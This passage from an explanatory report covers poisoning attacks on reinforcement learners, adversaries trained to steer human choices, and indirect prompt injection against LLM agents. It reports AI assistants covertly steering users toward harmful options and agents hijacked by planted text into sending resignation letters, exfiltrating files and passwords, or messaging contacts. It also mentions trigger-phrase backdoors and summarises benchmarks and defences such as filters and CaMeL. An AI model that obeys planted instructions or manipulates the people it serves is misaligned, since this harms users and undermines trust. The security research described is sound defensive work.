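These tests confirm the theory but show little about large problems, and Rakhsha and colleagues list large and continuous environments as future work. They also assume the attacker knows the true MDP exactly, which few real attackers would. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), a longer version of the work, covers an attacker who can manipulate rewards and transitions, and also concludes that forcing a target policy is easy under mild conditions.

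### Why caution does not solve the problem

A robust policy may not protect the learner. It prepares for the worst environment in an uncertainty set, but the learner has to build that set around estimates the attacker has already altered.

After the evenly split attack, the learner in the one-state example observes rewards of 0.75 for a and 0.85 for b. If it allows for an error of 0.1 either way, the worst-case rewards are 0.65 for a and 0.75 for b, so it still chooses b. The true reward for a is 1.0, which is outside the range of 0.65 to 0.85 that the learner considers possible.

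Widening the set does not stop the attacker. With an allowance of 0.3, the set contains the true rewards, but the worst case is now 0.55 for b and 0.45 for the alternative, so the learner still chooses b. The robust guarantee holds, because the guaranteed minimum was 0.55 and the learner gets 0.6, but such a minimum doesn't rule out the policy the attacker wants.

No learning algorithm can solve this from the poisoned data alone. If the attacker lowers the reward for *a* to 0.5 every time the learner tries it, the learner sees exactly what it would see if the true reward were 0.5. An algorithm that chose *a* under attack would also choose it in that case, where *b* is better. A defence therefore needs something the attacker doesn't control, such as a few trusted measurements or a limit on how much of the data the attacker can change.

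### What a defence can guarantee

Limiting the share of data an attacker can corrupt protects the learner in simple cases. If action a always gives a reward of 1.0 and the attacker can alter at most a tenth of the readings for a, the median reading is still 1.0. A learner that uses medians instead of averages is therefore safe.

However, the limit has to apply to each action's readings, not only to all rewards together. In the online example, the attacker altered only 500 of 10,000 rewards, or 5%, but those were all the readings the learner had for a. If the learner had used a fixed record of 10,000 rewards, half of them for a, the same 500 alterations would have affected a tenth of the readings for a, and the median would have remained reliable. The defence therefore also needs enough readings for actions that seem inferior, although collecting them means spending time on actions that may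 really be inferior.

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies an attacker that acts through a second agent's policy. It cites research on defences, including methods for learning from corrupted records and methods that certify a policy against poisoning.

One way to obtain such a certificate is to split the recorded episodes among many learners and let them vote. If 25 learners each get a separate batch and 20 of them favour action a in some state while 5 favour b, an attacker has to change at least eight votes to reverse the result. Each poisoned episode is in only one batch, so up to seven poisoned episodes cannot change the choice, whatever they contain. However, each learner has only a twenty-fifth of the data. The certificate applies only to the choice in that state, and it doesn't show that the choice was good.

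For online learning, the guarantee of Jin and colleagues weakens as C, the total change to the transition model, grows. C includes a change in every round in which the change is in force, even if the agent never takes the altered action, but the attacker expends effort only when the agent takes that action. A persistent attacker can therefore make C grow in proportion to the number of rounds with almost no effort per round, which makes the guarantee useless. The guarantee also does not help against false rewards, because it measures regret by the rewards that the adversary sets.

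By 2025 and 2026, much of the research on training-time attacks concerned language models, whose developers train them on web text and human ratings that outsiders can influence. A common attack plants examples that link a chosen behaviour to a trigger phrase, so the model behaves normally until the phrase appears. Developers can filter their data, record where it came from and test the finished model, but such measures do not amount to a guarantee for a large model trained on open sources. (Instructions planted in pages that a finished agent reads are a different attack, because they leave its training untouched.)

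### A model of human choice as the victim

People also learn from rewards, and someone else often controls when those rewards arrive. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an adversary to exploit this. Training it by reinforcement learning required far more practice than human volunteers could provide, so they worked in three steps.

1. They recorded people doing a task without an adversary and trained a small recurrent neural network, a type of network with a memory, to predict each person's next choice.
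2. They froze this network and trained an adversary against it by reinforcement learning. The adversary's state was the network's memory, and its reward depended on whether the network made the choice the adversary wanted.
3. They used the trained adversary on new people. The network followed each person's choices so that the adversary could tell what state of learning the person was in.

In the first task, people chose 100 times between two squares and saw a smiling face if they won a reward or a sad face if they didn't. The adversary's goal was to make them choose one of the squares, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each, so neither was better overall. It placed rewards on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it. For example, some people tended to try that square once, find no reward and go back to the target. The adversary put a reward on the other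 square just after they had left it.

In the second task, people saw a series of 350 shapes, one per trial, and had to press a key for the common shape but not for the rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about the person's responses. It moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but spread them out because a cluster would have made people more alert.

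The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round the person received 20 units and decided how many to send to a trustee. The trustee received triple that amount and returned some share of it. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two versions of the trustee, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal.

| Task | People recorded for the model | People tested | Result |
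|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target square 70% of the time, against 50% for equal choice |
| Rare shapes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investment, profit-seeking trustee | 232 | 209 | Trustee earned more than a random or a fair one |
| Investment, fair trustee | 232 (the same people) | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with the other trustees |

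All four differences were statistically significant. The profit-seeking trustee first returned large shares to win trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues give the earnings only in a graph, so the size of that effect is hard to state.

### How far these results go

To steer a learner well, an adversary evidently needs a model of that particular kind of learner, not just general knowledge of how rewards work. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested the adversary designed for humans on Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it drew only 55% of choices to the target. An adversary trained against Q-learning drew 73% of choices to the target when tested on Q-learning, but 58% when tested on the model of human choice.

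The model of human choice was imperfect too. In the task with two squares, the adversary steered the model to the target square in 76% of choices, but real people in only 70%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that this may be because the two groups of participants differed. They also warn that an adversary can push people into situations that the original recordings did not contain, where the model's predictions are less reliable.

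The tasks were short, and participants earned only 40 cents plus a cent for each smiling face or unit of money. The task with rare shapes included only people who made fewer than 32 errors, so its result applies to fairly attentive participants. Two extra errors in 350 trials would hardly matter in daily life, although it is notable that the adversary caused them by reordering the trials.

*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) has since used the investment game and the choice between two options to test language models instead of human participants.

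### Newer evidence from human participants

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced a public competition in 2019 with almost the same task as the one with two squares. Competitors had to place 25 rewards on each of two options over 100 trials so as to attract people to one of them. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people.

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the most successful algorithm, which was based on the idea that people like regularity and used no trained model. At first every second choice of the target option earned a reward, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. If the participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped and resumed only after they returned. The algorithm hid rewards on the other option while the participant was committed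 to the target, and left the remaining rewards for the last few trials.

The 262 people who faced this algorithm chose the target 69.8% of the time, about the same as in the experiment of Dezfouli and colleagues. They won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28, while the rest won 24.6. These groups were not randomly assigned, but the difference fits the way the algorithm worked, since people could find the hidden rewards by exploring.

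*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that, in the same competition, quantitative models shaped behaviour more successfully than psychological principles. This appears to contradict the success of the pattern-based algorithm. The most likely explanation is that Dan and colleagues compared reward schedules fixed in advance, whereas the algorithm of Shani-Narkiss and colleagues responded to each choice. If so, adapting to the person can let a simple method outperform an accurate model.

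A configurator can also influence what people believe about the rewards without changing the rewards themselves. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with an AI assistant. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Some assistants were designed to help, while others had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option.

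In financial decisions, people moved to a harmful option in 61% of cases with a manipulative assistant and 28% with a neutral one (the abstract gives 62% and 36%). In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were 42% and 13%. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of established psychological tactics made little difference to these rates. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial decisions, only 13% of those whose manipulative assistant had no list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Nobody lost real money, so people may have been less careful than with their own savings.

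### From the laboratory to the shop

The shop owner in the toy example has a less specific goal than a poisoner, because she wants profit and accepts any route that produces it. She could still pose her problem as a poisoner would, by making "walk past the snacks" the target policy and looking for the cheapest rearrangement that makes it the customer's best response.

The two settings differ more in how they treat the learner. In the non-cooperative configurable MDP, the customer best responds to the shelves as they are. Participants in the experiments did not best respond, and the adversaries exploited their deviations. A shop that did the same would replace the theoretical best response f(p) with a prediction fitted to its customers' past behaviour, as recorded by loyalty cards and website logs.

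Ramponi and colleagues acknowledge that methods which encourage the manipulation of users can harm society, for instance in a marketing campaign, but add that their own work is mainly theoretical and "can hardly be used in a malevolent way". This claim is fair for their algorithms, which assume a perfectly rational customer and a short list of layouts. It is less reassuring about the general approach, because Dezfouli and colleagues had already shown that a few hundred people's choices are enough to build a usable model of the customer, at least for a very simple task.

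### Teaching, regulation and manipulation

Rakhsha and colleagues note that poisoning is mathematically equivalent to machine teaching, which studies how best to teach a learner something the teacher already knows. The only difference is that in poisoning the teacher is an adversary. The one-state example can also describe a sponsor who pays for b, as in the reward shaping of Ben-Porat and colleagues, or a regulator who taxes a and subsidises b.

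| Who makes the change | Change | What the learner thinks b pays | What b really pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor offering a bonus | b raised by 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Regulator with a tax and a subsidy | a lowered by 0.25, b raised by 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Attacker falsifying the readings | a lowered by 0.25, b raised by 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.6 |

The sponsor, the regulator and the attacker each make the learner choose b by a margin of 0.1, and the regulator and the attacker solve the same optimisation problem. Compared with the 1.0 it earned from a before the change, the learner earns 0.1 more under the sponsor, 0.15 less under the regulator and 0.4 less under the attacker.

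Sabour and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which guides people openly through argument, from manipulation, which covertly serves hidden aims and often exploits people's biases. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask whether the steering would still work if the learner knew about it. The bonus and the tax work only because the learner knows about them. The false readings would fail at once if the learner knew about them, and the algorithm that exploits regularity would probably be much less effective if participants knew that both options held 25 rewards.

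Steering can leave people worse off even when it is visible, as the owner's layout does to customers who can see where the milk is. If anything is objectionable there, it is that she serves her own reward at their expense. The fair trustee's steering was as hidden as the profit-seeking trustee's and used the same learning method, but it aimed for an equal outcome for both players. Someone who thinks hidden steering is wrong in itself would object to both trustees, while someone who cares only about results would object only to the profit-seeking one.

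Consent can make hidden steering acceptable. A pupil who enrols in a course agrees to exercises chosen to change how they think, without approving each one. Participants in Dezfouli and colleagues' study signed a consent form, and Sabour and colleagues told their participants afterwards what the assistants had been trying to do. A shopper's consent is weaker and depends on whether there is another shop nearby. Taxpayers mostly cannot refuse, so a regulator's claim to legitimacy has to rest on public rules and elections.

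None of this appears in the optimisation problem, which makes manipulation hard to detect from behaviour alone. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) proposes an audit that fits a small neural network to each user's recorded choices and flags users whose responses to missing rewards have moved outside the normal range. The results are preliminary. The abstract of one version says that adversaries reshape the whole pattern of a person's responses, while another version says that they change only specific parts.

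They also report that 36% of people resisted, and that a person's behaviour beforehand predicts how susceptible they will be. Such predictions could help protect susceptible people, or help a manipulator select them. A good tutor also changes how people respond to setbacks, so an auditor who finds such a change would still have to ask who arranged the rewards, what the users knew and who gained.

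## AI agents acting on pages that others write

To poison a victim's training, an attacker has to interfere while the victim is still learning. If the victim is an AI agent that reads email and web pages, an attacker can also target it after training by writing something for it to read.

These agents are large language models (LLMs) connected to tools such as a mailbox, a browser or a bank account. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language, and the model decides which tools to use. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration with Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. The user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. OpenAI's simulated attacker had planted an email in the inbox with instructions addressed to the agent. The agent followed them and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation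 instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will process while working for someone else. (In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types the instructions.)

### The attacker as a configurator

The mailbox is part of the agent's environment, and the attacker is a configurator who controls a small part of that environment. The answers to the four questions from the start of the report are as follows.

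1. Whose reward? The attacker's, which is usually money or data. Most attackers don't care how well the agent does the user's task, so the game is general-sum. They may even want the task to go well, because a user who gets a good summary of their email has little reason to check what else happened.
2. Who commits first? The developer fixes the agent's policy, then the attacker writes the text, then the agent reads it. The attacker therefore responds to a policy that is already in place, like nature in a robust MDP. The robot at the fork gained from seeing the configuration before it acted, but it could trust what it saw. This agent sees the configuration partly through text that the attacker wrote.
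3. What can the attacker change? Mostly what the agent observes. A planted email leaves the tools as they were, so a payment still moves money and a message still reaches its recipient. Text is also much cheaper to alter than shelves, and one public page can reach every agent that visits it.
4. What does each side observe? An attacker can often use the same product and study how it behaves. The agent doesn't know whether anyone is attacking it. The user usually sees only the agent's final reply.

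### Where the decision process fits, and where it strains

Much of this setting fits the usual model. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test environment whose state consists of data such as an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. The agent acts by calling tools that read or change this state. It sees only what the tools return, so the environment is a partially observable MDP.

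Let c be the text that the attacker plants, C the set of texts they could plant, and V(π, c) the user's expected return if the agent follows policy π. A developer who prepares for the worst solves

max over π of [ min over c in C of V(π, c) ].

This is the robust problem again, with texts in place of transition models. It runs into three difficulties.

In an MDP, the reward is separate from what the agent observes, so a shop that moves the milk can't change what the customer came for. An LLM agent, however, learns what the user wants by reading text, and the attacker's text arrives in the same input. As Debenedetti and colleagues put it, LLMs lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data. An injection can therefore change the agent's goal as well as its beliefs about the world.

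The set C is also too large to list. A message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10⁴⁰⁰ forms, far more than the number of possible states in Go. A robust policy can still be possible for an infinite uncertainty set defined by distance from an estimate, but no known measure of distance separates harmless pages from harmful ones.

The worst case over all possible texts is so bad that the safest policy is to ignore everything outsiders write, but an agent that did this would be of little use. For example, one AgentDojo task is to pay a bill, and the agent has to read the bill to find the amount and account number. Users also sometimes want the agent to follow outside instructions, such as the installation guide on a program's website. AgentDyn, a newer test that *StepGuard* (2026) uses, therefore includes helpful instructions from third parties.

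### Attacks on real products

In June 2025, researchers identified EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to ilSoftware.it's *Browser AI sotto attacco*, an attacker could hide instructions in an email that took effect when the user asked for a summary of incoming mail. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

Later that year, the security firm Zenity showed that a manipulated calendar invitation could take over Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. The user only had to ask Comet to deal with the appointment. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that the agent then sent local files to an outside server and, in a second version, gave away the contents of the user's password manager. Comet acted for the attacker using abilities that Perplexity had given it, so the attack required no conventional software bug.

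Zenity later found more than 20 problems in products from five companies. In one test, described in Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, the researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter, and it messaged every WhatsApp contact of the logged-in user. Zenity considered Atlas the best protected of the products it tested. Zenity reported the findings to OpenAI in January 2026, and OpenAI says it has since strengthened Atlas.

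Those were all demonstrations by researchers, but attackers have tried this too. According to ilSoftware.it, Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, first saw large-scale indirect attacks in real use in late 2025. They included attempts to get past checks on advertisements and to extract confidential instructions from commercial services. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a collection of test pages for detectors, contains 32,187 cases built from injections that appeared on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. These findings show that people plant such text, but not how often agents obeyed it or what damage resulted.

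### Measuring how often attacks work

AgentDojo is the older of two widely used benchmarks. It simulates an office suite, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and each pairing of a task with a goal is one security test. The office suite, for example, has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which gives 240 tests. The four workplaces together have 97 tasks and 629 tests.

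Ordinary code checks the final state of the environment to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use another LLM as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

In 2024, the models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks without any attack. Attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the text. Most models' success rates on the user's tasks also fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often fail to carry out the attacker's instruction even when they try to.

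The attacks in that evaluation were mostly generic. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead collected attacks through a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The organisers included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and from the British and American governments' AI institutes. They wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent used office tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the participant had to make the agent take a specific harmful action by writing one piece of outside text, such as an email. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give no sign of what had happened.

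The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these percentages can be misleadingly high or low.

- They count only attacks that also passed the test of the final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its headline rate.
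- They average over all attempts, including early trials. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, but participants still found a working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.
- The participants knew the whole conversation up to the point of attack and the exact action they needed to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, given how much the participants knew, but a more skilled attacker with the same knowledge could exceed them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that an automated attacker, tested against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the competition's scenarios, succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human participants.

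Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether attacks from the competition carry over between models, by running 2,679 of the successful ones again on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a model anyone can download, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Practice on a weak open model therefore seems to be poor preparation for attacking a strong closed one, unlike in Go, where people learned a strategy from attacks on an open program and used it against other programs. However, an attack that beats the strongest model will probably work on many others.

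### What developers report about their own models

In July 2026, Anthropic published three sets of tests in its system card for Claude Opus 5. A system card is the safety document that accompanies a new model. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In all these tests, the model could reason at length before acting.

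| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 4.8, no filters | Claude Opus 5, no filters | Claude Opus 5, with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 7.03% (23) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Operating a computer | 14 | 200 | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browsing | 129 | 10 | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

The improvement over the previous model is large, but the averages hide how unevenly the successful attacks are spread across scenarios. The 0.54% in the second row is 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. Attacks in that scenario succeeded about once in 13 tries, and none succeeded in the other 13 scenarios.

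For the coding result, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 against an attacker trained on earlier models. An attacker trained on Claude Opus 5 itself might have done better. In the computer test, by contrast, the attacker trained directly on the test cases.

The zero in the last row is encouraging, but it comes from only 129 scenarios. If these were a random sample of everything the agent will meet, a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% would be compatible with seeing no failures. They are not a random sample, because attackers look for cases that the tests left out. In the same month, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One of the products was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

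In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol (the largest version), 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Anthropic tested the same three models with attacks from a follow-up to the public competition and found the opposite order, with attacks succeeding most often against Luna and least often against Sol.

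| Model | OpenAI's tests: attempts that succeeded | Anthropic's test: chance of a success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 2.0% |

The order of the three GPT models evidently depends on which attacks the tester chose. The columns measure different things, so the sizes of their numbers can't be compared, but that shouldn't affect the order. Anthropic's comparison also favours its own model, so a reader may reasonably want someone else to repeat it. For the previous generation of models, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of setting, OpenAI for one, and Google for none.

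### Three places to intervene

Developers can act on different parts of the robust problem.

| Defence | What it changes | Which attacks it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Training against a learned attacker | The agent's policy π | Texts similar enough to those used in training |
| Filters | Which texts reach the agent, or which of its actions take effect | Texts and actions that the filter recognises |
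| Restrictive system design | What any text can bring about | Every text, but only for the actions that the design rules out |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that defences tested only against fixed attacks look far stronger than they are. Attackers who adapted to 12 such defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero.

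### Training against a learned attacker

OpenAI's December 2025 account of Atlas describes a method close to adversarial training in simulators. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an LLM to write prompt injections that make the browser agent carry out a harmful task. The attacker can test and revise each injection in a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the agent would produce. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the attacks that worked.

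The simulator shows this attacker the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see, so OpenAI hopes the attacker will find weaknesses before outsiders do. The attacker found some strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, and it could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps.

Its successor of July 2026, GPT-Red, learned alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid failure it caused, and the defenders earned theirs for resisting the attack while still finishing the user's task. Without the second condition, a defender could do well by refusing to do anything. OpenAI reports that the resulting training didn't reduce GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities. *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, also scores the user's task and the attack together.

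OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to produce attacks for training GPT-5.6. Afterwards, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red could still adjust its texts from one try to the next, but it had finished its own training before GPT-5.6 learned to resist it. In the Go experiments, defended versions of KataGo held off the attackers they had trained against and then lost to new ones. Training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 would therefore be a more informative test.

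OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, a setting where customers can be the configurators. After practising on a close simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order another item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel someone else's order.

OpenAI uses this training but writes that prompt injection, like online fraud, is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and that firm guarantees are hard to give. Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has issued a similar warning.

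### Filters

A filter leaves the agent's policy unchanged. One type inspects incoming text and tries to remove dangerous members of C before the agent reads them. Another inspects the agent's next action and blocks it if it looks harmful. Anthropic uses both types in what it calls auto mode, the setting that gave the zero result in the browsing tests.

Filters have clearly helped in some tests but made little difference in others. In an earlier set of browsing tests by Anthropic, improved safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. In the coding tests of July 2026, a filter on incoming text lowered the rate for Claude Mythos 5 only from 0.45% to 0.41%.

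Anthropic argues for using two filters because an attack has to defeat both. If each filter misses one attack in ten, and the misses are independent, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. This is good protection against someone who tries once. But an attacker who can test texts freely on their own account needs about a hundred tries to find one that works, and can then plant it on as many pages as they like. Limiting repeated attempts and having staff investigate suspicious ones therefore matter about as much as the filters' accuracy.

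False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. If one page in 10,000 contains a prompt injection and the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, it raises about 100 false alarms for every real attack. Users will soon stop reading the warnings or turn the filter off.

### Limiting what a page can bring about

The remaining approach is to assume that some texts will fool the model and to limit what the agent can do when that happens. In the terms of this report, this shrinks the set of configurations the attacker can reach. The simplest version removes one of the agent's abilities. After Zenity's demonstration, Perplexity blocked Comet from opening local files, using ordinary program code that no text can override. OpenAI recommends that people use Atlas without logging in to their accounts whenever the task allows it. An agent that isn't logged in to a mailbox can't be tricked into sending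 a resignation letter from it, but it also can't do legitimate tasks there, such as setting up an out-of-office reply.

CaMeL, a 2025 design, tries to keep an agent's abilities while controlling how outside text can influence them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) classes it as an example of the "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans the task and never reads outside text, while a second model reads outside text but can't use tools. Paying a bill would work roughly as follows.

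1. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: open the file, find the amount and the account number, make the payment.
2. The reading model extracts the amount and the account number from the file.
3. The system labels both values as coming from the file.
4. Before the payment, ordinary code checks the labelled values against a rule, such as "pay only accounts that the user has paid before".

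Whoever wrote the bill can still affect the amount and the account number, but they can't add a step that forwards the user's email, because the program was complete before any model read the bill. An undefended agent in AgentDojo's banking environment could have called any of 11 tools after reading the bill.

This protection doesn't depend on the wording of the attack, so nobody has to list the texts in C. Like a guarantee for a robust MDP with a small uncertainty set, it holds only if its assumptions do. If the rule about accounts is missing, the agent will still pay a forged bill. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out another weakness. The system runs plans in a restricted form of Python, and some features of that language make it hard to prove where information can flow.

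According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than several simpler defences and lost comparatively little usefulness. How much it loses depends heavily on the task. The design suits paying a bill, because the steps are known in advance, but not installing a program from an online guide, because the system has to read the guide to learn the steps. The rule about accounts would also stop the user from paying a new plumber unless the system asked for permission first, which is only useful if people read the requests.

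The design also does not protect against ordinary lies. If a shop's page falsely claims that its milk is the cheapest in town, an agent looking for cheap milk may buy it, even though the page contains no hidden instructions. The agent has followed its plan using false information.

A limit on one agent may also not restrict the other agents it deals with. In one of Zenity's tests, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, but Amazon's shopping assistant completed it at Atlas's request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* addresses this problem in systems where several agents exchange messages. Any definition of what an attacker can reach has to include everything the agent can ask others to do.
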